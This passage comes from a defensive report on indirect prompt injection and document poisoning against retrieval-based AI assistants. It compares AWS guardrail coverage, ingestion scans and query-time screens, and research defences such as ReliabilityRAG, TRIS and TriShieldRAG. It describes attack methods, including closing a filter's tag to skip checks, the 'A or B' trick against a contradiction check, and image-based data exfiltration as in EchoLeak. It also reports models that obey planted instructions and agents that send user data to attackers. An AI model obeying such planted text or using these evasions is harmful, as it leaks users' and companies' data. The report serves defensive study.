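SecurityWeek says Noma reported the problem to Google in May 2025, while SC Media says June, probably because Noma wrote the date as 05/06/25. Google resolved it by November. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* reports that Google changed how Gemini Enterprise and a related product, Vertex AI Search, work with their retrieval and indexing systems, and separated the two products so that they no longer share language-model workflows. Levi says that Google hasn't disclosed the technical details, so we can't tell from the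 published fix whether Google now scans documents on arrival, screens them at retrieval or relies on something else.

### What Amazon's guardrails inspect

Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for running language models, has a set of filters called Guardrails, including a prompt-attack filter that looks for attempts to override a model's instructions. Attaching a guardrail to a company's search assistant usually doesn't protect it against planted documents.

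AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* defines prompt attacks as something users write. The developer's software puts tags around the user's text, and the prompt attack filter checks what is between them. If there are no tags in a prompt sent through InvokeModel, AWS's basic call for running a model, this filter checks nothing, while the other filters check the whole prompt.

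| Setup | Does the prompt-attack filter read the retrieved passages? |
|---|---|
| AWS retrieves the passages and writes the answer, with a guardrail attached | No |
| An AWS flow only retrieves passages | No, because the company can't attach a guardrail to that step |
| The company builds its own prompt for InvokeModel, without tags | No |
| The company builds its own prompt and tags only the question | No |
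| The company builds its own prompt and tags the passages too | Yes |
| The company sends the passages to the filter separately before the model answers | Yes |

The first row relies on Barking Iguana's *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection in RAG*, a blog post written partly with a language model. It reports that, according to AWS's documentation, a guardrail on a knowledge base covers the question and the answer but not the retrieved passages. The second row comes from AWS's *Include guardrails in your flow in Amazon Bedrock*. A flow is a sequence of steps that a company sets up in Bedrock.

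AWS gives inconsistent advice on checking retrieved passages. The example RAG prompt in AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* treats the search results as coming from trusted sources, so only the question needs checking. That may be reasonable for manuals that only a few employees can edit, but in a mailbox, the filter would not check an email like EchoLeak's. HKU SPACE's *Securing Amazon Bedrock Agents*, which reposts another AWS article, recommends tagging any text that includes retrieved or other outside content as user input so that the filter checks it.

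A company that tags retrieved passages should also change the tags with every request. AWS lets the developer add a suffix of up to 20 letters and digits to the tag's name, and recommends a new random one for each request. If the suffix never changed, an attacker who learned it could write the closing tag into a document, and the filter would skip everything after it.

Sending the ten retrieved passages to the filter separately also lets the company's software drop one that fails and answer from the other nine. If the passages are all in one tagged prompt, a single planted instruction could get the whole request blocked. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a call, ApplyGuardrail, that the software can use to check each passage without running a model.

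Microsoft seems to have drawn the boundary differently for Copilot. According to Ravia, its classifier was supposed to keep planted instructions from reaching the model, so its scope included retrieved email. The EchoLeak email got through because the classifier misjudged it.

### Size limits

Some checks accept only a limited amount of text at a time. AWS has a separate service for detecting toxic language, which takes up to ten segments of up to 1 KB each per call, so the twelve-page travel policy, at about 25,000 characters, would need at least three calls. The service detects insults and hate speech, so it wouldn't catch a false hotel limit or a politely worded instruction.

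Bedrock's check on whether an answer follows from its sources has larger limits: 100,000 characters of source text, 1,000 of question and 5,000 of answer, according to Barking Iguana. Ten 500-character passages fit easily, but a question could exceed its limit if an employee pastes in a supplier's email, and a long report could exceed the answer limit. The company has to decide in advance whether to split text that is too long, refuse it or pass it through unchecked.

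Barking Iguana suggests also using this check to catch planted instructions, but it would probably fail, as with a false hotel limit, because the planted passage would be among the sources.

### How AWS filters files on arrival

AWS publishes two workflows for checking files before a knowledge base indexes them. Both start when someone uploads a file to a storage area that AWS calls a bucket.

The first method removes hidden text by reading an image of each page. The upload goes into one bucket, an intermediate PDF into another, and the final plain text into a third. The knowledge base reads only the third bucket, so unconverted files can't enter the index.

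The second workflow starts with the language detector that AWS recommends for finding encoded text. If its confidence falls below a threshold (AWS gives 85% as an example), a language model tries to decode the text. A classifier then labels the document suspicious or not. The workflow stores suspicious documents in a second bucket for human review and leaves the others where they are.

AWS doesn't say whether a suspicious document leaves the first bucket. If the knowledge base reads from that bucket, the next update could index the document while it is still waiting for review. An update could also index a file before the classifier flags it, even if the classifier needs only a minute.

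A company can close this gap by combining the two designs. New files would go into a bucket that the knowledge base can't read, and software would move them to a readable one only after they passed.

The filter also covers only files that arrive through the bucket. If the company connected its wiki directly to the knowledge base, wiki pages would bypass the filter.

### How the index learns about edits and deletions

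Bedrock's knowledge base keeps a table of the chunks it has already processed and uses it at each update to identify which chunks to add, change or delete. The index changes only when an update runs. AWS suggests starting one automatically whenever a new file appears in the final bucket.

With the first workflow, however, the knowledge base tracks only the filtered copy, not the original. When someone uploads a new version of the travel policy, the workflow runs again and should replace the copy, as long as the file name stays the same. Deleting a file doesn't start the workflow. If the finance department finds a false hotel limit in a file and deletes the file, the plain-text copy stays in the final bucket and the assistant keeps answering from it. The company would need to add a step that deletes the copy whenever someone deletes the original.

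Renaming a file could cause the same problem, because the index would then hold both the old copy and the renamed one.

### Whom a poisoned document can reach

Access permissions limit which users' questions can retrieve a poisoned document. If the assistant searches only documents the user is allowed to read, an email sent to one employee can affect only that employee's answers, while a false page on the company wiki can affect everyone's. AWS describes how to use user roles to enforce these limits at retrieval, and how to remove sensitive data before storage.

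The filtered text file in AWS's first workflow is a new file, so it may not have the original's permissions. If the workflow doesn't copy them, a document meant for five people could become searchable by the whole company.

Permissions do much less to protect the employee who does retrieve the document. EchoLeak and GeminiJack both exploited access that the assistant legitimately had. An attacker looking for salary data would send a malicious email to the HR director, and it wouldn't matter that no other employee could retrieve it.

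The number of connected sources therefore affects how much an attacker can steal. Noma's researchers say a company chooses in advance which sources Gemini Enterprise can use, and the system then has access to them for every question. If employees mainly ask about policies and projects, excluding years of old email would inconvenience them little and keep it out of an attacker's reach.

Assistants that can act need another limit. Barking Iguana advises that retrieved text alone should never be enough to send, pay for or delete anything. In Amazon's AgentCore, a service for building AI agents, the agent can hand a proposed action back to the company's software and wait for a person to approve it. Requiring approval would stop an email that the model tries to send, but not the image trick, because the browser loads images automatically.

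Permissions also affect how much evidence each check can use. Suppose only the finance department can open the expenses handbook, which gives the correct Berlin limit of €150. When an engineer asks about Berlin hotels, the retriever can return the false €400 page but not the handbook, so a query-time screen misses the contradiction. An ingestion scan that can read every document would find it, but the account it runs under would be a valuable target for an attacker. The scan's warnings could also reveal confidential information, for example by telling the wiki page's author what the finance handbook says when the author isn't allowed to read it.

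### Running a quarantine

In the last step of AWS's second workflow, a human reviews a bucket of suspicious files. The guide doesn't specify who should do the review or how someone whose file is held can object.

If the finance department uploads a new travel policy with an instruction to disregard all previous versions, a classifier could easily mistake it for an attack, because planted instructions often use similar words. If it does, the new policy goes into quarantine and the old one stays in the index. Unless someone reviews the file or tells the finance department, employees will keep getting last year's hotel limits, which can be as harmful as a successful poisoning attack.

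Every held document therefore needs an owner who must decide by a deadline. The right owner depends on why the check flagged the document. Security staff can judge whether a sentence is aimed at a language model, but only the finance department knows whether €400 is the correct limit.

The false-positive rate determines whether reviewers can keep up with the documents held for review. A company that adds 1,000 clean documents a day would hold 10 of them at a rate of 1%. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take under two hours. At the 20% rate of the D1 detector in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, the company would hold 200 and need about 33 hours of review a day. A company can measure its false-positive rate before it blocks anything by using, for example, the setting in AWS's prompt-attack filter that reports detections without acting on them.

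The person who uploaded a held document should get a notice and be able to appeal, since they may know something the reviewer doesn't, such as that the limit really has gone up. But an attacker with an employee's password could appeal too, so a second person should decide, as with edits to important documents. The notice can identify the flagged passage but shouldn't include the detector's score, which would help an attacker adjust the wording until it passed. Outside senders shouldn't get a notice.

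Email can have a simpler process. The company can keep a suspicious message out of the assistant's index but leave it in the employee's mailbox to read as usual. The employee can decide whether to release it to the index, so nobody else has to read private mail. Someone who received the EchoLeak email would probably have found it odd that a stranger was explaining their company's leave rules. A false alarm affects one person and does little harm, so a company can set a much stricter threshold for outside email than for the wiki pages that everyone relies on.

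## Where can the check go when the source is the open web?

When an assistant answers from the web, where a check can go depends on how the assistant gets its pages. Almost anyone can publish those pages, and the assistant often reaches them through another company's index. A company that runs a document assistant, by contrast, controls the index even when outsiders write some of the documents.

Some assistants use their provider's own search engine, as Google's AI Overviews does. Other assistants send the question to another company's search service, get back a ranked list of links with short extracts, and then fetch some of the pages live. A company can also limit its assistant to approved sites.

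| Arrangement | Who could run an ingestion scan | Can the assistant's operator see the result? |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's own index | The provider, when its crawler collects a page | Yes, if the provider also operates the assistant |
| Another company's search service, then live pages | The search company, on its own copy | Usually not |
| An approved list of sites | The operator, if it copies the sites into its own index | Yes, for its own copies |

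Operators who use another company's search service generally get ranked results and little other information. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence for web-search assistants that was tested on documents from Google Search. These had no reliability scores, so the researchers had to estimate each document's reliability from its rank.

When an assistant fetches a page live, its operator first sees the page after the question arrives. The operator can still run many of the checks used at ingestion, because it has the whole page and its markup. But it has to run them while the user waits, and it can compare the page only with others fetched for the same question.

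### How common planted instructions are

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched October 2025 pages from 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for instructions to AI systems. It confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Rai's figure of about 15,300 comes from the same study, but it includes instructions found by searching two other services for suspicious phrases, so it doesn't show how common such instructions are.

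The search also shows why scanning the web in advance is hard. The researchers looked only for 3,963 fixed phrases because they judged machine-learning detectors too expensive at that scale, and the search still took four weeks on 50 parallel workers. At AWS's price of $0.08 per 1,000 text units, checking 1.2 billion pages of 5,000 characters each would cost $480,000.

The phrases matched 27,860 passages, but 57% of the matches were not planted instructions. Tutorials, source code and news reports about these attacks contain the same wording. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of clean pages would produce far more false positives, about 12 million, or roughly 1,240 for every page with a confirmed instruction.

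A check at query time covers far fewer pages than a scan at ingestion. If an assistant read ten random pages for each of 50,000 questions a day, about four of those 500,000 pages would contain a confirmed instruction. Search results aren't random, though, and an attacker can aim a page at a popular question.

The true number of planted instructions is certainly higher than 12,075, because the search could miss instructions with other wording or in another language and didn't cover most pages behind a login. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found a 32% rise in malicious instructions between November 2025 and February 2026.

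### What the instructions ask for

Most of these instructions don't try to change an answer. Of all 15,387, including those from the other two services, 8,894 try to disrupt the AI system, typically by telling it to return random numbers. Another 4,093 tell it not to reuse personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 try to expose automated visitors. Only 13 try to steal data. Some instructions fall into more than one group.

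Site operators placed about 81% of the instructions found in Common Crawl, so many of them are probably meant to deter companies that copy pages without permission. For a search assistant, the most relevant are the 1,521 meant to improve someone's reputation. For example, 540 pages of one site contain an instruction for the model to treat the page as the authoritative source on its subject and trust no other.

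Khodayari and colleagues tested whether such instructions work by asking 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of them. Each model received every page in four forms.

| Form of the page | Runs in which the model followed the instruction | Runs that failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the rendered page's structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
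| Full server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models followed 8% of the instructions in plain text. This was probably the most dangerous form because removing the markup makes a hidden instruction look like an ordinary sentence. The rates for HTML and the full response were lower partly because many of those inputs were too long for the model and produced no summary. In six cases, a model identified an instruction and obeyed it anyway.

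An operator should check a fetched page before converting it to plain text, while the software can still tell which parts a reader would see. Extracts from a search service usually arrive as plain text, so the operator can't check them this way.

Converting pages to plain text removes some instructions. About half of the 15,387 instructions were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page. An assistant that extracts only the page's text would never pass these to the model.

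### When the fetched page differs from the crawled one

The gap between checking a document and using it is wider on the web, because the scanner may read a search company's stored copy while the model reads the live page. Khodayari and colleagues searched the Internet Archive for older copies of pages containing planted instructions. The instructions were already in 93% of the copies from three months earlier but only 66% of those from a year earlier, so a scan of the year-old copies would have found nothing in about a third of them.

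Many instructions also disappear. In January 2026, about three months after the crawl, the researchers reopened the pages that had instructions in ordinary HTML elements and could no longer find 1,583 of the 4,608 instructions (34%). Some sites may have been hiding the text from automated browsers, so the researchers reloaded the pages in an ordinary browser and checked them by hand.

A page can also change because its address has a new owner. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) examined large AI training datasets that stored captions and the web addresses of images, but not the images themselves. When a domain's registration expired, anyone could buy the domain and put different images at the listed addresses. People who downloaded the dataset later would get the new owner's images with the original captions.

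In split-view poisoning, the people who compiled a collection and those who later download it get different content from the same address. An attacker could have bought domains that had been expired for months and so gained control of a modest fraction of a collection.

A search assistant that trusts a page because of its address can also be fooled, because the address can change hands. Suppose a Berlin hotel closes and its domain expires. A fraudster could buy the domain, copy the old website and change only the phone number for bookings. If the search company hasn't crawled the page since, its index still has the hotel's text, so a scan of the index would check only the old page, while an assistant that fetches the live page would get the fraudster's number.

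A site can also show different content to different visitors at the same moment. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes a server that uses each visitor's technical characteristics, or fingerprint, to detect AI agents and send them a different page containing hidden instructions. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarize a site's products, and the instructions make the agent send data from the user's browser to the attacker.

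A crawl-time scan of such a site can be correct and still useless, because the crawler may have received the harmless version. The Common Crawl search would also have missed any page that the site showed only to AI agents.

Two lightweight checks might reveal a difference. The assistant could compare the search service's extract with the page it fetched, and flag the page if it lacks the extract's text. Or it could fetch the page again with software that presents itself as an ordinary browser, then compare the two versions. A mismatch doesn't prove an attack, since news sites change constantly and many pages vary with the visitor's location. Both checks would also miss an instruction that the attacker added to an otherwise unchanged page for every visitor.

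### ReliabilityRAG and search rank

Operators who can't see a search company's scan results can still see how it ranked each page. Shen and colleagues argue that rank is useful evidence of reliability, because search engines have spent more than two decades fighting attempts to manipulate their results. An attacker would have to get past those defences before the assistant retrieved the page.

Suppose an employee asks a web assistant for the phone number of a Berlin hotel, and the search returns five pages. The first two give the correct number, the third is a review with no number, and a fraudster's pages in fourth and fifth place give a false one. ReliabilityRAG works as follows:

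1. The language model answers the question five times, using one page each time. The review leads to "I don't know", so the software drops it.
2. A smaller model compares every pair of answers. If it puts the probability of a contradiction at 0.5 or higher, the software links the two pages in what the researchers call a contradiction graph.
3. The software finds the largest group of pages with no links between them. If several groups are equally large, it takes the one with the higher-ranked pages.
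4. The language model answers the question again, using only the pages in that group.

Here the two correct pages form one group and the two false pages form another. This version of the method uses rank only to break ties between groups of the same size, so it picks the correct number, which ranks higher. If the fraudster added a third page, the false group would be larger and would win, even if its pages were at the bottom of the results.

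For up to 20 pages, the software can simply test every possible group, which takes milliseconds.

### What the guarantee requires

Shen and colleagues prove that the selected group is unlikely to contain a planted page if the attacker controls at most a fifth of the retrieved pages. Let k be the number of pages retrieved and m the number of honest ones. Let ε₁ be the chance that the smaller model sees a contradiction between two honest answers, and ε₂ the chance that it misses one between an honest answer and a planted one. The theorem requires

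ε₁ < μ/m and ε₂ < ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ)em)

where e is about 2.718, and μ and δ are small constants, with μ below ½ and δ below 1. When k is large enough, the probability that the group contains no planted page is then at least 1 − e^(−O(k)), which approaches 1 as k grows.

With ten pages, two of them planted, m is 8. If μ is ¼, the smaller model must keep false contradictions below about 3% of honest pairs and miss fewer than about 23% of real conflicts. The smaller model in the study scores about 91% on a standard test of whether two texts agree, conflict or do neither, and 70% on a deliberately harder one. Those scores don't measure ε₁ or ε₂ directly, but they suggest the 3% limit is hard to meet. The limit gets stricter as the number of honest pages grows, falling to about 0.6% for 40 honest pages. It is unclear from the theorem whether ten pages are "large enough".

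If the smaller model made no mistakes, the method would keep exactly the honest pages whenever fewer than half of the pages were planted.

The proof assumes that honest pages agree and that planted pages contradict them. Honest pages may disagree about a contested subject, and the method would then favour one side. An attacker could plant an instruction that leaves the answer correct but makes the assistant send private data elsewhere. The check would miss this attack because the answer would contradict nothing. The first step gives the model the planted page on its own, so the operator should make sure the model can't take actions at that point.

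### How well ReliabilityRAG worked

In the main experiment, the researchers replaced one of ten retrieved pages with one that contained planted instructions, and placed it either first or last in the ranking. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini, with the percentage of correct answers for the two question sets and a judge model's scores out of 100 for the biographies.

| Task | Defence | No attack | Planted page first | Planted page tenth |
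|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA | None | 77 | 49 | 64 |
| | RobustRAG | 71 | 68 | 70 |
| | ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 |
| Natural Questions | None | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 |
| | RobustRAG | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| | ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 |
| Writing biographies | None | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| | RobustRAG | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| | ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG protected answers about as well as, or slightly better than, RobustRAG, which combines separate answers. It also lost almost no accuracy when there was no attack. Its biggest advantage was in writing biographies, probably because it passes whole pages to the model, while the version of RobustRAG tested here combines keywords from the separate answers.

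It is less clear that the contradiction check caused the improvement. In another test, the researchers reversed the smaller model's verdicts at random, up to half the time, at which point the verdicts are effectively random. Even at that rate, Mistral-7B answered 51% of RealtimeQA questions correctly with the planted page in tenth place, against 12% with no defence and 60% with the verdicts intact. Most of the improvement in that test therefore didn't depend on finding contradictions. Mistral-7B seems to give extra weight to whatever comes last in its prompt, so discarding some pages almost at random may have helped by often removing the planted one.

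For larger sets of results, the researchers rely more on rank. The software draws 20 samples of two pages each from a set of 50. Each page is 0.9 times as likely to be drawn as the one ranked just above it. The model answers once per sample, and the software looks for the largest group of answers that don't conflict.

With Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, the final selection included a planted page for 61% of questions when the page ranked first, 12% when it ranked 25th and 0.8% when it ranked last. This version therefore depends heavily on attackers being unable to reach the top of the results. The experiments don't test whether attackers can do so, because the researchers set the planted page's rank themselves.

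Khodayari and colleagues offer some indirect support. They found that planted instructions were less common on the 10,000 most popular domains and most common on those ranked between 100,000 and one million. But rates were also high on some of the most popular job-listing and shopping sites. A page can probably reach the top of the search results more easily when few good pages answer the question, as when someone asks for a small hotel's phone number.

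Shen and colleagues also tried an attack to get past the contradiction check. The planted page contained an instruction to answer "A or B", where A is correct and B is false, because the smaller model rarely detects a conflict between "A or B" and "A". With the page ranked first, it entered the final selection for 72% of questions instead of 61%. Accuracy didn't fall, because the model usually chose A when other pages supported it. They tried only this attack on the check, with one model and one set of questions.

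### Running ReliabilityRAG on cheaper hardware

On a powerful graphics processor, ReliabilityRAG raised the median response time with Mistral-7B from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds for ten pages and from 0.25 to 1.32 seconds for 50 pages. Answering from individual pages or samples took most of the extra time. With ten pages, comparing the answers took only 0.03 seconds.

Kumar and Sahaym's version of this check was a contradiction filter they re-implemented. It took about 7.3 seconds per question on a desktop processor and removed 42% of clean documents. It missed 79% to 100% of the planted passages, depending on the collection.

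Their test differed from the original in two ways. They apparently compared the passages themselves instead of the short answers that a language model draws from them, which would slow the comparisons and keep irrelevant passages in the graph. They also planted five passages for each question, so that planted passages made up as much as 75% of the candidates, far above the one fifth that the theorem allows. Their results don't contradict the theorem, but they suggest that an operator can't save money by skipping the separate answers, and that an attacker with five well-placed pages can defeat the check.

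### What a cached copy protects against

An assistant can avoid live pages altogether by reading only the copies stored in a search index. This is called cached-only browsing.

| Event | If the assistant reads the live page | If the assistant reads the cached copy |
|---|---|---|
| Someone poisons the page after the crawl | It gets the poisoned text | It gets the earlier text |
| A fraudster buys the expired domain | It gets the fraudster's page | It gets the old page until the next crawl |
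| The site sends AI agents a different page | It gets the version for agents | It gets the version sent to the crawler |
| Planted instructions make the assistant open an address that contains stolen data | The request reaches the attacker | The request goes no further than the cache |
| The owner removes poison after the crawl | It gets the clean page | It gets the poisoned text |
| The page was false from the start | It gets the false text | It gets the false text |

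The index operator can scan each cached copy once, and the result stays valid until the copy changes. Cached-only browsing also closes one route for stealing data, because the attacker's server never receives a request from the assistant. For this to work, the software must refuse any address that isn't in the cache instead of fetching it live. It must also prevent the assistant's answer from leaking data, since EchoLeak sent data out through an image that the employee's browser loaded.

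Caching doesn't make a page trustworthy. All 12,075 instructions from Common Crawl were in stored copies, and an assistant reading those copies in January 2026 would still have received the 34% of HTML instructions that had disappeared from the live pages. A site can also recognise a search company's crawler and send it the poisoned version, which then reaches everyone who relies on the cache.

Cached copies can also be out of date. If the hotel changes its phone number, the assistant will keep giving the old one until the next crawl. For today's news or current prices, the operator may have to allow live pages and check them on arrival.

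### Approved sites

If a company's assistant needs only a few dozen websites, the company can copy them into its own index and treat them like any other documents. Scanning 100,000 pages of 5,000 characters each for planted instructions would cost about $40 at the AWS price above.

A site with a trustworthy operator can still carry text from untrustworthy people. Of the 285 Common Crawl hosts with planted instructions, 81 had them in users' comments and 25 in other material from third parties, such as job postings, which together make up 37% of the affected hosts. A company could therefore approve only particular sections of a site, such as a supplier's product manuals but not its customer forum.

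Approvals on the list should also expire. A company that approved the Berlin hotel's domain last year would still trust it after the fraudster bought the name, so someone has to check ownership from time to time. If an approved page redirects the assistant to another address, the software has to check that address against the list too.

An approved list also leaves fewer pages to compare. If the hotel's own website is the only approved source for its phone number, ReliabilityRAG has no other page to check it against. The company has to rely on the hotel keeping control of its website, and on noticing if the number changes.

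## What does running both checks add?

A company that runs both checks hopes the query-time screen will catch whatever the ingestion scan let through. Suppose 100 poisoned documents arrive and each check, used alone, misses 30 of them. If the screen's mistakes have nothing to do with the scan's, it also misses 30% of the documents that got past the scan, so 9 get past both. If both checks fail on the same documents, all 30 get through. In general:

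Miss rate of the pair = the scan's miss rate × the share of the scan's misses that the screen also misses

The checks' separate miss rates don't reveal that last share. Someone has to run both checks on the same documents and record each verdict.

If the company blocks a document whenever either check flags it, a second check can't reduce false alarms. Suppose each check flags 1% of clean documents. The pair flags 1% if both are wrong about the same documents, 1.99% if their errors are independent, and 2% if they are never wrong about the same one. In the worst case, the checks miss the same poison but flag different clean documents, so the pair still misses 30% of the poison and flags 2% of clean documents. That seems quite possible, because a fluent false claim contains nothing that most checks can detect, while one check may wrongly flag contract clauses and the other FAQ headings.

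The company could instead block only what both checks flag. If the checks' errors were independent, the false alarm rate would fall to 0.01%, but the company would miss 51% of the poisoned documents.

Running the same detector twice on the same text adds almost nothing. Rai's classifier missed 1.3% of malicious passages without the user's question and 0.6% with it, so running it both ways could lower the miss rate by at most 0.6 percentage points compared with running it only with the question.

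Repeating the check helps when the text has changed. Suppose 20 of the 100 poisoned documents were poisoned by edits made after the scan. The scan misses those 20 and 30% of the other 80, which is 24 more, for a total of 44. The same detector at query time checks all 100 and misses 30. Running it in both places also misses 30, so the scan saves waiting time here but catches nothing extra.

### What the scan can pass on

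The scan can also help the screen by storing each chunk's source, trust level and scan date with it, along with the detector's version and score. The trust level has to come from the account that uploaded the document, because an attacker can write anything in the document's own metadata. Kumar and Sahaym bar such fields from their detector's input for this reason.

One use for the trust level is in ranking the retrieved passages. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, describe a defence with three layers, the second of which gives each passage this score:

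Trust = 0.45 × source + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance

Consistency measures how many words the passage shares with the other retrieved passages, and relevance is the retriever's own score. Approved sources get 1.0, unknown ones 0.5 and those marked as poisoned 0.1. The system drops passages that score below 0.35.

With these weights, the system can keep a passage it has already marked as poisoned. At a consistency of 0.7 and a relevance of 0.8, such a passage scores 0.045 + 0.245 + 0.16 = 0.45. A passage from an approved source scores at least 0.45 whatever it contains, so this layer could never remove a false hotel limit from the finance employee's account. For a bad scan result to count, the system should exclude the passage outright instead of letting the other terms offset the result.

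The source can also change the threshold. Kumar and Sahaym start from the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that a passage is poisoned and ρ the number of times worse a miss is than a false alarm. Blocking costs less than admitting when p × ρ is at least 1 − p, which means that p is at least 1/(1 + ρ). A source's record then multiplies the odds of poisoning by a factor κ, so the rule becomes:

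Block if p ≥ 1 / (1 + ρκ)

A source with no history has a κ of 1, and κ can range from 0.25 for a good record to 20 for a bad one. If a miss is ten times worse than a false alarm, the threshold for blocking a passage is 9.1% for an unknown source, 28.6% for a trusted source (κ = 0.25) and 0.5% for a distrusted source (κ = 20).

The rule assumes that the source and the text are independent evidence. If the system also multiplied in a stored score from the same classifier it runs at query time, it would count the same evidence twice.

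Kumar and Sahaym's results can't show whether trust improves detection, because in their data the source label alone separated poisoned from clean passages perfectly. Even with that advantage, the trust adjustment changed few final decisions in one hard test, on padded medical passages, where the detector missed 98.3% of the poisoned passages without it and 97.9% with it. The detector scored most of them so low that no permitted value of κ could change the decision.

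A stored scan verdict can also determine when to run a query-time check that requires generating extra answers. Testing five retrieved passages by leaving out one at a time takes six generated answers instead of one. If 1% of chunks, spread at random, have no up-to-date verdict, about 4.9% of questions will retrieve at least one of them. Running the test only for those questions brings the average to about 1.25 answers per question. If 10% of chunks lack a verdict, the average rises to about three.

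### Two layers in *RAGuard*

Few papers on layered systems report results for each layer on its own. One exception is *RAGuard* (July 2026), which describes a two-layer system and is separate from Cheng and colleagues' filter.

The first layer is a retriever trained on pairs of genuine passages and poisoned rewrites to rank the genuine ones higher. The second is the leave-one-out check, which scores each passage by how much the answer's meaning changes without it, and raises the score if removing the passage also makes the model more certain. The system then removes the highest-scoring passage. The table shows results on a Natural Questions collection with 10% of the documents poisoned.

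| Setup | Attack success rate | Correct passage in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retriever | 10.1% | 25.9% |
| Trained retriever | 7.2% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary retriever and leave-one-out | 0% | 25.9% |
| Trained retriever and leave-one-out | 0% | 31.4% |

The trained retriever found the correct passage more often, but the leave-one-out check had already stopped every attack, so the experiment could not show whether the first layer adds protection. The counts are also small. The first two success rates are consistent with 7 and 5 successes among 69 questions, and zero successes among 69 would be unsurprising even if the true rate were 4%.

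The test also favoured the leave-one-out check, because at most one of the five retrieved passages was poisoned. The check is known to be weak against multiple poisoned passages that support one another. The paper describes an experiment with two to four such passages but reports no results from it.

Neither layer scans documents at ingestion. The trained retriever admits every document, though a company adopting it would have to embed its whole collection again because the retriever produces the stored embeddings.

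### Three layers in *TRIS*

Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, tested a September 2026 defence with three layers between the retriever and the model. The system retrieves 50 passages, and each layer removes some:

1. **Clustering.** A second embedding model converts the passages into new embeddings, the software sorts them into three clusters, and only the largest cluster stays.
2. **Overlap.** The software removes a passage if its opening words nearly match the question.
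3. **Consistency.** A language model answers the question from memory, then judges each passage separately. The software removes passages that strongly contradict the answer, unless they show evidence of a genuine update.

All three run at query time. The second and third need the question, and the first needs the set of passages retrieved for it.

The next table shows attack success rates on Natural Questions, with about 100 attempts in each setup. The plain attack starts each poisoned passage with a lightly reworded version of the question. The optimised attack uses the retriever's calculations to choose words.

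| Layers | Plain attack | Optimised attack | Added time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | about 74% | none |
| Clustering | 33% | 57% | 13 ms |
| Overlap | 4% | about 71% | 8 ms |
| Consistency | 68% | about 71% | 2.9 s |
| Clustering and overlap | 3% | 53% | 12 ms |
| Clustering and consistency | 11% | 27.8% | 2.3 s |
| Overlap and consistency | 3% | 68% | 0.15 s |
| All three | 9% | 27.8% | 15.2 s |

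Against the plain attack, adding a second layer to the overlap check makes no measurable difference, since Bin Munir and colleagues treat differences of up to three points as noise. Against the optimised attack, clustering and consistency work much better together than separately. If each reduced the attack's success rate by the same proportion as it does alone, the combined rate would be about 55%, but it was 27.8%. A likely reason is that the attack needs several poisoned passages in the prompt, and each layer alone may remove too few to change the answer.

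Adding a layer can also make the results worse. The plain attack succeeded 9% of the time with all three layers, against 3% with only clustering and overlap. The gap was larger on HotpotQA, at 31% against 12%. Bin Munir and colleagues attribute the increase to the consistency layer, which removes clean passages worded differently from the model's own answer.

The best combination also depends on what the attacker knows. When the attacker paraphrased the question instead of repeating it, the overlap check removed almost nothing, and attacks still succeeded 32% of the time against the first two layers. Adding the consistency layer cut this to 15% and raised the share of correct answers from 43% to 61%, but added 16–19 seconds per question. Bin Munir and colleagues suggest running it only when the other two layers disagree, which happened for 21% of HotpotQA questions.

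*SilentRetrieval* (2026) similarly found that light filters weren't enough against its own attack, and that it worked best to both check the retrieved passages and limit how much each one could influence the answer.

### The closest test of a scan and a screen together

None of the studies described so far tests an ingestion scan that doesn't know the question and a screen of the retrieved passages on the same poison, both separately and together. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review, recommends filtering at ingestion, during query processing and after retrieval, but doesn't test the combination. Kumar and Sahaym tested two filters that could run at ingestion, but ran them on retrieved passages and didn't combine them with the other filters. Pathak and Sharma's query-traffic detector caught every attack, so an ingestion scan could not have caught more.

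*TriShieldRAG* comes closest. Its first layer, the Ingest Guard, looks for repetitive wording, unusual embeddings and telltale phrases. The second layer is the trust score described above. The third has three language models from different companies answer the question and vote. If the models disagree, the system drops the least trusted third of the passages, retrieves again and holds a second vote.

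The Ingest Guard is only partly an ingestion scan, because its most important test checks whether a document contains the exact target question, and a real scan wouldn't have that question. Mohanty and colleagues also allow the guard to run on the retrieved passages, and their cost figures suggest it did in the experiments. They call the two placements equivalent because the verdicts are the same, but rejecting passages after retrieval leaves gaps in the results, and rejecting them before indexing doesn't.

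The evaluation used PoisonedRAG's released passages, five for each of 100 questions, in the full Natural Questions collection. The complete system cut the attack success rate from 79% to 1%, and the guard accounted for nearly all of the reduction. Every poisoned document scored exactly 0.500, the lowest score the guard blocks, and all of that score came from the test for the target question.

Then they left out the question and gave each document an ordinary title. The guard blocked none of the 500 documents. The attack succeeded 62% of the time on Natural Questions, against 56% with no defence, and 85% of the time on HotpotQA, against 86%. The two later layers therefore failed to stop the poison the guard had missed, and they seem to have made the attack slightly more successful on Natural Questions.

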